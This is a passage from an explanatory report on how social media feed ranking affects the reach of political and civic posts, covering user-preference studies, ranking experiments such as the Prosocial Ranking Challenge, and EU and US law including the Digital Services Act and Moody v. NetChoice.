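The model also undermines the argument from Meta's 7% rise in time spent, because either kind of change could have caused the rise. But it doesn't show that people want more politics. A political quarrel may be as moreish as a comic clip. If so, people who read every reply may sincerely want fewer quarrels.

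There is some evidence that what young Americans click on differs from what they say they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* reports that people aged 18 to 24 said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When 20 of them arranged a news feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The study deliberately excluded people who showed no such gap, but only four were dropped for this reason. A greater weakness is that people may choose more serious reading for someone else than they would read themselves.

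### Which political posts users wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether a ranked feed gives people the politics they want. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

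| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

Ranking showed people angrier and more hostile political tweets, and reading the tweets it selected left them feeling worse about their political opponents. The largest relative increase was in tweets from the other side, so ranking did not limit people to tweets from their own side.

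Overall, participants liked the ranked tweets more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied). But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Both differences are small. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so that time, the company's usual measure of success, would not have shown that users liked the feed's political tweets less.

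This is the best evidence that complaints about politics are partly complaints about ranking. The same people, following the same accounts, would have preferred calmer political tweets to the ones Twitter picked. The study compared political tweets only with other political tweets, so it doesn't show that they would have preferred the calmer ones to nonpolitical tweets. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each had to follow at least 50 accounts.

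The researchers built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Insults aimed at the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. A tenant rating posts about rent, for example, might reject a landlord's insult to tenants but keep a tenant's insult to landlords.

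Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly hear from those who agree with them. The result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Users might welcome polite posts from opponents if the pool contained any. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side.

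People also find it hard to describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviews helped participants add preferences they had left out of their own written descriptions. Participants overwhelmingly approved the additions but did not prefer the resulting feeds. The interviews had collected more preferences without establishing which mattered most. For example, a user who asks for "local news" and "nothing angry" hasn't said whether they want to see an angry post about their own street.

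### The setting most people never touch

When users' wishes are weak or unclear, the default setting determines much of what they see. In 2025 Instagram and Threads replaced their opt-in setting for political recommendations with three levels, with "standard" as the default. An opt-out system would instead recommend political posts to everyone except those who switched them off.

The effect can be large even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users that matches the 2019 survey, 150 like lots of politics, 460 are worn out by it, and 390 feel neither way.

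| Setting | One in ten of those with a view act on it | Everyone with a view acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 15 get political recommendations | 150 get them |
| Opt-out | 954 get them | 540 get them |
| Three levels | 46 less, 939 standard, 15 more | 460 less, 390 standard, 150 more |

If few people change the setting, the tenants' association could reach 15 strangers under one default and 954 under another. Even if everyone with a view acts on it, the default applies to the 390 who have none. If the setting has three levels, the company also decides how much politics counts as "standard".

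The number of people who change such settings is uncertain. In Pew's 2016 survey, 31% of social media users said they had changed their settings to see fewer posts from a particular person because of politics. This suggests annoyed users do act, but muting one person is easier than finding a general control in a menu. Meta does not appear to have published figures for its political setting. Many Instagram users learned of the 2024 limit only after it was on, so their failure to switch it off is weak evidence of what they wanted.

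Defaults also matter for how the whole feed is ranked. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred the algorithm and 38% chronological order. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Australia's government has moved to make chronological feeds the default. The poll supports that choice for users overall, but not for the heaviest users. Preferring a chronological feed also doesn't mean wanting less politics, since the chronological feed in the 2020 Facebook experiment contained more political posts and fewer uncivil ones.

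### Disliking fights and wanting less civic content

Meta reasoned that because people dislike political fights, they want less political content, and its 2024 limit also covered posts on social topics. The surveys support the first claim well and the second to some extent, but offer little support for a limit that treats a hearing notice, a petition and an insult alike. A poll could settle much of this by showing people examples of each and asking which they would keep in their feeds.

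Political content also covers more than many users probably have in mind when they complain about it. Columbia Journalism Review collected replies to Mosseri's plans for Threads. Parker Molloy, a transgender journalist, said that much of the country considers their entire existence political. Lora Kolodny, a CNBC reporter, argued that almost any topic could count as political and that such a policy "oppresses activists and advocates". Users who want fewer arguments about elections may not want to lose posts about transgender people's lives or posts from activists.

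Part of the objection to Meta's defence is that people can want something as citizens that they skip as consumers. *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 80% of Americans think criticism from news organisations keeps politicians in check, while 16% think it keeps leaders from doing their jobs. Many of the 80% must scroll past such criticism most days. Likewise, *Americans think social media can help build movements* (McClain, 2020) reports that 80% considered social media effective for raising awareness of political or social issues. Pew published that figure three weeks after reporting that 55% of users were worn out by political posts, so many people must have held both views.

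Chance discoveries also matter, because people can't express a preference for news about a hearing they don't know about. The Conversation points out that many Australians, especially younger ones, come across news on Instagram without looking for it, and argues that a default limit removes this route to political stories.

It is hard to decide who should say what the public needs to know. Meta's 2021 exemption for government agencies, for example, did not cover people campaigning against those agencies. Users shown civic posts they don't want might also ignore them or leave the platform. These are good reasons to let people reduce the politics in their feeds, but weaker reasons to reduce it by default for the large group who were neither worn out by politics nor keen on it.

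## Can a feed carry more public-interest speech, and at what cost?

Researchers have put more news and calmer political posts into live feeds, and in most of their tests people kept using the platforms about as much as before. The rules they tried mainly favour established news organisations and posts with broad appeal. Some of these rules would have removed a notice of a council hearing from a tenants' association, and a rule that rewards agreement between political camps could exclude a cause that most people dislike.

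### Asking people what was worth their time

The least disruptive change is to add to the score the predicted chance that the viewer would say the post was worth their time. In the invented example, a formula that rewarded likes and viewing time gave the council notice 0.10 and the comic clip 0.30. Suppose the model also predicts a 60% chance that this viewer would call the notice worthwhile and a 30% chance for the clip. Any weight above about 0.67 on that prediction then ranks the notice above the clip.

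Facebook has known for years why such a term might help serious posts. Ten months after the Ferguson protests began, Facebook's *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015) explained that people sometimes want to see posts about a serious current event without liking or commenting on them, much as Tufekci had argued. Facebook first responded by counting viewing time, which funny videos also collect. Later, its *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) described using survey answers to identify links that people would find worthwhile. Under the approach in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021), Facebook moves posts up the feed if they resemble ones people called worth their time, and down if they resemble ones people said were not.

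Meta has since found that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want from video. For *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), it asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. Its earlier rules of thumb were right only 48.3% of the time when they marked something as a true interest. But better guesses about interests won't necessarily help civic posts, because few tenants would list rent hearings among their interests. Asking viewers whether a post was worth their time would be better for this purpose.

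Outsiders can't tell how much the surveys have helped civic posts, because Meta gave the surveys more weight in 2023 while it was limiting political content in other ways. The nearest independent test is the stated-preference feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which was calmer than Twitter's ranked feed but showed people fewer posts from the other political side.

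### Teaching YouTube that a viewer likes news

A feed can also change when its predictions change, even if its formula stays the same. *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that played news videos in a background tab the user couldn't see. YouTube added the videos to the user's viewing history and began to predict an interest in news. The videos came from 39 outlets that Ad Fontes Media, a ratings company, considered reliable and fairly balanced.

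The researchers first tried this on 8,600 automated accounts that replayed real people's viewing histories, then ran a month-long live experiment with 2,142 frequent YouTube users. After a week of recording, one group got the background videos for two weeks. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section, and a third had no change.

The background videos increased news viewing, but the banner did not. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the background-video group watched about one more news video per active day than the control group, and the news share of their viewing was 16 percentage points higher. They did not spend less time on YouTube.

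This result bears on whether low reach comes from ranking or from audience taste. If people avoided news because it bored them, better recommendations should have made little difference. Some of them evidently watched little news because YouTube offered them little. The failed banner is weaker evidence, since people ignore banners on most subjects. The measure of news is also broad, because it counts everything from a news channel, including football coverage.

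Watching more news had no measurable effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or their feelings about the other party. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reported better results from a different method, encouraging people to follow news accounts. Perhaps people learn more from sources they have agreed to follow than from videos that appear in their feeds, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

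Outsiders have also added news without changing the ranking. Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, ran 28 bots on Twitter for two weeks. When people tweeted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle, the bots replied with a link to a related section of a news site. The experiment covered 28,457 users, and Li and colleagues count it among the field tests that increased engagement with news.

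### More news, or news higher up?

To show people more news, a platform can add news posts to the feed or raise the scores of those already there. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with 13,835 AI agents in place of people. At each of twenty steps, an agent read forty real Twitter posts and chose which to like, repost or comment on, and whom to follow.

| Feed | News engagements per agent per step |
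|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 |
| Two news posts added at random places | 0.227 |
| Four news posts added at random places | 0.363 |
| Two news posts added and moved to first and third place | 1.618 |

Moving two of the posts up the feed produced a sevenfold gain, while doubling the number of posts helped much less. The sevenfold figure is probably much too large, because the simulated agents took in the whole feed as one long text and concentrated on the beginning. In the control group, 70% of actions fell on the first three posts. Li and colleagues checked their simulation against the YouTube experiment and found a similar gain for each extra point of news in the feed, but that check covered only adding posts, not moving them up.

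Evidence from people points the same way with smaller numbers. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular page with the same ten posts in different orders. A post in sixth to tenth place had about 40% lower odds of attracting a reader than the same post at the top. The screenshots may understate the effect, because they contained only ten posts, while a low-ranked post in a real feed can sit below a hundred others.

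*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) uses data from Reddit's main US politics community to estimate how much engagement a feed would lose by favouring credible news. Moehring estimated that moving a post from second place to first brought it 43.6% more comments, then modelled rankings that rewarded comments on posts from credible publishers as well as total comments. In the model, putting credibility first reduced total engagement by 5.0%. A milder version reduced it by 2.0% and raised credible publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points. Reddit never ran these rankings. Because every post in the data was political news, the results also don't show how much engagement a feed would lose by replacing entertainment with news.

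### Turning down the loudest accounts

Another approach lowers the scores of accounts that would otherwise dominate. William Brady of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management and his colleagues tested this in the Bluesky experiment in which engagement ranking promoted political fights. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds, assigned at random. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of a small number of extreme users.

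People who used the third feed saw less toxic and outraged content than people who used the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. But they also saw fewer political posts, according to Kellogg Insight. After the election, users of the engagement feed also saw 57.3% more political posts than users of the chronological feed.

Two descriptions of the experiment differ on how the third feed worked. Kellogg Insight reports a rule that showed less of certain accounts without judging content. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The difference matters to activists because a limit on how much of the feed one account can fill applies to everyone, whereas a toxicity score requires someone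 to decide when an angry post counts as toxic.

A limit on frequent posters would suit a tenants' association that posts twice a week. It would also weaken the Italian extremist pages' tactic of posting more. But newsrooms post all day, and so does a protest group on the day of a march, so a crude limit would cut civic content that people want.

Chronological feeds, which favour frequent posters, don't reliably increase civic content. People saw less politics in a chronological feed than in the engagement feed on Bluesky. On Facebook in 2020 they saw more than in the ranked feed, but untrustworthy posts increased much more steeply than political ones.

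### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest live test, a competition to design better rankings. "Prosocial" here means intended to improve relations between groups. Researchers submitted ideas, a panel of academics judged them, and the organisers tested three of the entries along with two rankings of their own.

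Participants installed a Chrome extension. Whenever they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension sent roughly the first fifty posts to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts before the page appeared. The server also received the control group's posts but returned them unchanged, so that everyone had the same delay. The final sample was 9,386 people, and the experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025.

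The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so they could easily be due to chance.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as reasoning and compassion | (−0.015) | (−0.30) | (+0.15) | (−0.025) |
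| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, outrage and scaremongering | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | (−0.016) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | (−0.020) | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.064 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones likely to interest both parties | (−0.011) | (+0.06) | −0.51 | (−0.010) |
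| Add News | Added news from 95 vetted outlets, up to 15% of posts | −0.044 | −0.38 | (+0.19) | −0.068 |

Polarisation here means how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties was about 40 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and it narrowed by 1.5 points. On its own, the 1.5-point change narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level, but it is similar to an earlier result. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a live test on X that pushed hostile partisan posts down the feed. Stray and colleagues report that the test narrowed the gap by 2.1 points in ten days.

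The rankings had no clear effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. It is surprising that Add News didn't clearly increase knowledge, since its designers built it to inform people. But each survey tested people on only five headlines, so it may have missed what they learned.

### What the platforms would lose

Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X while the extension was recording, so the changes are around 7% on Facebook and 11% on X. The paper presents these figures as the result for all five rankings together, but its detailed tables give almost the same numbers for the two "bridging" rankings alone. A simple average of all five would put the gain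 on X at about 0.13 minutes, so the headline figures probably describe only those two.

Diverse Approval had the worst result for a platform. It cut time on X by about 17% and likes, shares and other actions by 24%, without clearly reducing polarisation. Add News did reduce polarisation, but its users reported worse experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may find news unpleasant, or may have missed posts from accounts they follow. Missed posts are a better explanation for Challenging Stereotypes, since Add News removed no posts.

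The sample limits how far these results generalize. All participants did a good part of their browsing on a computer, 62% were Democrats or leaned that way, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The experiment didn't record time on phones. It also couldn't show what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everybody, because politicians and publishers might adapt their posts to the new ranking.

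Stray and colleagues have left the question of how many political posts people saw to a companion study, but the designs partly answer it. Add News necessarily increased the amount of news, while the two bridging rankings only reordered the posts that the platforms had supplied. Diverse Approval guaranteed a minimum amount of civic content, but the content it removed to do so matters more to activists.

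### Approval from both sides

Diverse Approval replaces the usual weighted sum with the lower of two numbers:

score = min(value to an average Republican, value to an average Democrat)

Diverse Approval used a language model to guess, on a scale from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average supporter of each party would find each post. A post passed if it got at least 3 for both parties. The guesses were not systematically checked against what Republicans and Democrats really thought. X's Community Notes, which attach corrections to misleading posts, follow a similar principle but use ratings from real people.

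The software replaced the civic posts in each batch with approved ones. If civic posts made up less than 15% of the batch, it added more until they reached that share. Most feeds were already above 15%, so the software changed which civic posts people saw much more than how many.

A member of the tenants' association would probably not see the hearing notice. Unless the software made a mistake, it would recognise the notice as civic and remove it, even though the member follows the association. The software matched human judgements of what was civic 89% of the time. The replacement posts came from a fixed list made up largely of news media, civil society organisations, state governors and members of Congress. From 14 November the designers also excluded city and state politics, to concentrate on posts of national interest. After that, a notice about one city's rents could not be shown as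 a replacement, however many local Republicans and Democrats wanted to read it.

Challenging Stereotypes also disadvantaged calls to action. It added posts only if they passed filters against niche subjects, outrage, gloom and strong partisanship, and on Facebook another filter removed event announcements. These filters would exclude the angry post about the councillor who owns nine flats and, on Facebook, the plain notice.

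The two bridging rankings are less harsh on activists because they don't remove posts. Their formula starts with the average of six qualities, each scored from 0 to 1, so a post that is fully a personal story gains 1/6, or 0.167. In the version that lowers toxic posts, full moral outrage subtracts only 1/18, or 0.056. A tenant's furious post about a rent rise can therefore gain more points than it loses if she describes what the rise did to her family. The penalties add up if she also insults the landlord, calls all landlords parasites and threatens one of them. A post that says "The council votes on rent rules on Thursday at seven" incurs no penalties, but it has no story, compassion or curiosity to raise its score.

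### Would the Freedom Riders have passed?

In 1961 the Freedom Riders, a group of Black and white activists, rode buses together through the American South to challenge segregation. Many Americans now admire them, but in a Gallup poll that year far more people disapproved of them than approved. A rule that judges each post by the lower of two groups' scores could have hidden their appeals, because strong support from one group cannot make up for a low score from the other. A post that scores 5 with one group and 2 with the other would fail, while a post that scores 3 with both would pass.

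The result would have depended on which groups the rule compared, because that choice determines whose objections can stop a post. Republicans and Democrats were not the main opposing camps on civil rights, and when Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats voted for it. An appeal might have satisfied the average member of each party and still failed a test that compared white Southerners with Black Southerners.

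Diverse Approval has one safeguard against this problem: its criterion is whether people would find a post valuable and interesting, not whether they agree with it. In 1961, a newspaper report of a mob attacking a Freedom Riders' bus might have passed even among people who wished the riders had stayed at home, but the riders' own call for volunteers would have been less likely to pass. A movement would then reach strangers mainly through other people's descriptions of it, roughly as movements did before social media.

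A cross-party approval rule would also have held back the segregationists. Most unpopular causes are never vindicated the way the civil rights movement was, and software cannot identify the exceptions from ratings alone. Engagement ranking is also biased, because it favours causes that start arguments, whatever their merit. No live test has yet measured how a cross-party approval rule affects the reach of minority causes, so the size of the risk to them is unknown.

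A platform could reduce the risk by counting approval as one term in the score instead of requiring it. A post that one side loves and the other hates would lose points but could still reach its supporters. The platform could also apply the rule only to recommended posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. The association's members would then still get their notice, but it would rarely reach anyone else.

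### Who draws up the list?

Most of these tests depend on a list of approved sources. Add News and the YouTube experiment took their lists from ratings companies. For Challenging Stereotypes, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest accounts, then added others and dropped those that rarely published suitable posts. Such lists can keep out the untrustworthy material that came with Facebook's chronological feed. But only listed sources gain reach, and lists based on ratings leave out groups that nobody has rated, such as tenants' associations.

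Yu and colleagues assume that citizens should see some verified news, and admit that this premise is open to criticism. They compare a feed that serves only what people want to a diet of ice cream for breakfast and cake for dinner. The comparison works better for news in general than for any particular item. Most people would accept that a feed can contain too much of what users want, but landlords and tenants will disagree about whether the association's post is something citizens should see.

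Users could make some of these decisions themselves, as they did when they chose the values behind their feeds in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. This removes the need for an official definition of what is good for the public. However, those feeds could only reorder posts that X had already selected for its "For You" feed. Someone who cared about fairness in housing would see the posts that best matched that value first, but would still miss a post about a council hearing on housing if X had left it out.

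## What can the law require of a feed?

Neither EU nor US law gives a civic group, such as a tenants' association, a right to appear in anyone's feed. EU law requires large platforms to explain their ranking, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and assess how their systems affect public debate. US courts would probably strike down a law ordering platforms to show more civic posts, though they might accept rules that treat all posts alike.

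### Is there a right to be seen?

The association wants to publish its notice, Meta claims the freedom to choose what it promotes, and the city's residents have an interest in hearing about a vote on their rents. The law gives much stronger protection to publishing than to reaching an audience.

The European Court of Human Rights considered an offline version of this conflict in *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003). Residents of an English town wanted to collect signatures against building on a playing field, but the town centre was a shopping mall and its private owner turned them away. The court ruled against them because they could still knock on doors and write to newspapers. It left open whether a state would have to step in if a private owner's ban prevented any effective exercise of free speech.

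The case for a right to reach builds on that exception. If most residents get their local news from a few feeds, hiding the notice does nearly as much damage as deleting it. But the association can still use leaflets, email and other apps. A bigger difficulty is that people's attention is limited, so showing them the association's post means leaving out another. Landlords and spammers would also have the same right. Somebody would have to decide how many people each post should reach, and if the government did this, it would be ruling on posts that criticise it.

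Narrower claims avoid most of these problems. A company could be required to deliver the association's notice to its followers, who have already asked to see its posts. It could also be required to tell account holders about a demotion, which takes no space from anyone else. Both duties concern how the company treats posts and don't guarantee an audience. EU law comes closest to recognising them.

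### What platforms must disclose in Europe

The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, whose strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most important criteria. *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that platforms don't have to list every parameter.

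This disclosure duty could reveal a special rule for politics, but probably not how much the rule reduces the reach of political posts. In the invented example, cutting the weight on political comments from 15 to 3 dropped the council notice below the comic clip. The platform could have truthfully told users that "comments count for more than likes" both before and after the cut.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can help someone who suspects a shadowban, because it requires a platform to give reasons when it demotes a post for being illegal or for breaking the platform's terms. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had breached the DSA by restricting the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without a proper explanation. But a post doesn't break Meta's terms just by being political, so the company could argue that a general demotion of political posts requires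 no notice.

### Risk reports and researchers' data

Very large platforms must also assess each year whether their systems could harm civic discourse, elections or freedom of expression, and reduce the risks they find. Outside auditors check their compliance. In principle, these duties cover a general loss of reach for civic content, even when it isn't specific to any one account.

"Harm to civic discourse" can mean too much politics or too little. A company can argue that angry posts damage public debate and that demoting them is the remedy, while the association sees the same demotion as the damage. The DSA doesn't specify how much politics a healthy feed contains. The company also writes the report, and Meta left its demotion of political content out of its EU post-election reports.

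Article 40 of the DSA lets outsiders check on the largest platforms by requiring them to open data to regulators and approved researchers. According to *Regulating high-reach AI*, platforms' terms of use had hampered independent research before the DSA. Verfassungsblog (2023) predicted that auditors could also use the researchers' findings. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

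The Italian study of Meta's demotion relied on such data, from a research library that Giglietto credits the DSA with enabling. The library shows view counts only for posts with more than 100 views, so counts were missing for 5.4% of re-elected members' posts and could be missing for almost everything a small tenants' association publishes. Data access can't restore anyone's reach by itself, but it is the best of these tools for detecting a loss of reach among politicians and newsrooms. The 100-view threshold makes it a poor tool for detecting the same loss among local groups.

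### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. That version doesn't have to be chronological. A feed of the most-liked posts in the country could qualify, and the association's posts would get very little reach in it.

Facebook and Instagram had chronological feeds, but they were hard to find, and the apps returned users to the profiled feed. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to the Irish regulator with other organisations in April 2025, then sued Meta in Amsterdam that September. It used a fast procedure for urgent cases because parliamentary elections were due on October 29.

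On October 2 the district court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice of feed, even after they closed the app, and to make the option easy to reach. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, explains that the court thought making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. Meta had argued that any order should end with the election and that it needed six to twelve months to comply, which together would have meant it never had to change anything.

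An appeal court suspended enforcement until December 31, so the old design was still in place during the election. Meta introduced the changes on January 6, 2026, but about 4% of users were not due to get them until mid-March.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave its judgment in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) on March 10. Meta had by then stopped contesting the finding that it broke the DSA, saying it would challenge that finding in separate full proceedings, so the court dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. The court treated users' freedom to gather information as part of freedom of expression. This reasoning protects the audience's interest but gives speakers no claim to be shown. The court kept the penalty at €100,000 a day but doubled the maximum to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance.

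Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the alternative feed lost useful functions. The court didn't consider this because the group had not based a claim on it. A company might therefore comply with the order while making the alternative unpleasant to use.

Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled by late August. Bits of Freedom reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") that Meta now seemed to comply with all the orders, although the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. Checking compliance had taken months, partly because Meta shows different designs to different users. The orders cover only the Netherlands, and Fabbri warns that a win for Meta could bring the old design back.

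The case shows that a court can change a feed without deciding which posts deserve attention, so this approach gives a government little opportunity to favour its own speech. The gain in civic reach is probably small. If one in twenty of the association's 2,000 followers chose the chronological feed, 100 people would have a better chance of seeing the notice, provided they opened the app soon after it was posted. The chronological feed would not show it to people who don't follow the association. Fabbri also ends by asking whether people will use the control they have won.

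### The Commission's open case on demotion

On April 30, 2024, the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against Meta over several matters, including its handling of political content, Eunews reported. The Commission suspected that demoting political content breached Meta's duties to inform users, let them appeal, and assess risks to civic debate.

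Thirty-one months later, the Commission had still not reached a finding on the visibility of political content. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reported on November 30 that the inquiry was continuing. Meta had already reversed the policy. A decision could still deter future demotions, but it would come too late for any campaign the policy affected.

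On the same day, the Commission made Meta's promises about reports and appeals binding. Within four months, Meta must give users who challenge a removal or demotion a text box to explain why and let them attach up to three files. This change will help the association only if someone tells it about the demotion.

The European Commission's recent findings on feed design concern health rather than politics. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook were addictive by design, citing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*). In November it objected to "rabbit holes" of TikTok videos about subjects such as sadness and body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Remedies might reduce the advantage of clips that hold people's attention longest,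 but they might also shorten sessions, in which case people would see fewer posts of every kind, including notices of hearings.

A finding on scam advertisements may be a better guide to how the Commission could act on civic reach. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, criticised Meta for failing to analyse the risk properly, even though the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. The same reasoning could apply to a risk report that leaves out a platform's demotion of political content. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that would have been nearly $10 billion on its 2024 revenue, far more than the maximum penalty in the Dutch case.

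The European Commission's powers under the Digital Services Act (DSA) also carry a risk, because the Commission both proposes EU laws and polices the platforms where people campaign against them. The DSA's term "civic discourse" is vague enough that the Commission could use it to press platforms to show less of the speech it dislikes. The DSA doesn't let it order a platform to promote the Commission's own posts, and the courts can review its decisions. But a company facing a large fine may change its ranking before any court reviews the case.

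### A parade or a shopping mall?

American law starts from the platform's freedom of speech. In 2021 Texas prohibited large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida protected large news outlets and posts by or about election candidates. Neither law would have helped the tenants' association much, because Meta demoted political content regardless of viewpoint and the association is neither a candidate nor a large news outlet.

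In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to feeds such as Facebook's. The court had earlier ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply, and that Massachusetts could not make parade organisers admit a group whose message they didn't want. A platform that ranks posts by its own standards makes the same kind of choice, and a state may not override it merely to improve the balance of debate, which rules out the most obvious legal remedy for a loss of civic reach.

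The court did not decide whether this protection extends to algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", as quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown*. A feed run by such an algorithm may be more like a shopping mall than a parade. In 1980 the Supreme Court let California require a mall to admit students collecting signatures, and the owner was not expressing anything by letting shoppers in.

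A company that deliberately demotes politics has a strong claim to be exercising editorial judgement. That claim may be weaker if its software buries a hearing notice only as a side effect of predicting clicks. X could therefore have lost some legal protection by advertising that it has removed nearly all hand-written rules from its ranking. It would probably argue that choosing to count a reply ten times as much as a like is also a judgement about what people should see. No Supreme Court ruling settles whether such a choice is enough to earn protection.

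*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the American privacy group EPIC, adds that states may regulate even protected curation if they have a valid reason other than balancing opinions. How strong that reason must be depends on what the law targets. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains that a law aimed at particular content faces strict scrutiny and usually fails. A law that applies regardless of content may face only intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

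Two appeals court rulings from 2025 suggest how a legislature might use that difference. The Eleventh Circuit held that a Florida law on children's use of platforms with "addictive features" was probably content neutral. The Ninth Circuit partly rejected a challenge to a California law on personalised feeds for minors, finding that the law's definition of covered sites was also content neutral. Protecting children is an easier interest to defend than improving adults' knowledge of council business. Even so, a law requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed would be more likely to survive a challenge than one requiring more civic posts, because the second would have to define "civic" and would therefore target content.

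American courts have upheld duties to publish factual terms of service, but they disagree about whether platforms can be required to explain individual decisions about content. The Eleventh Circuit thought that explaining millions of these decisions a day would burden platforms' speech, while the Fifth Circuit saw no undue burden. The Supreme Court did not resolve the dispute, so it is unclear whether an American law could require platforms to notify users when their posts are demoted, as the DSA does.

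### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, asked the public to report cases of platforms restricting users because of their speech or affiliations, including by shadowbanning.

The FTC's investigative powers could reveal more than the replies. It can demand internal documents, which might include ranking weights and records of demotions. It can also act against deceptive business practices, which avoids some of the problems in *Moody* because the issue is whether a company kept its word. Meta, for instance, told users in 2024 that Instagram's political limit would not affect posts from accounts they followed. If internal records showed otherwise, the FTC could pursue the false promise without deciding how much politics belongs in a feed. However, the likely remedy would be an accurate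 description, so Meta could keep a demotion as long as it described it accurately.

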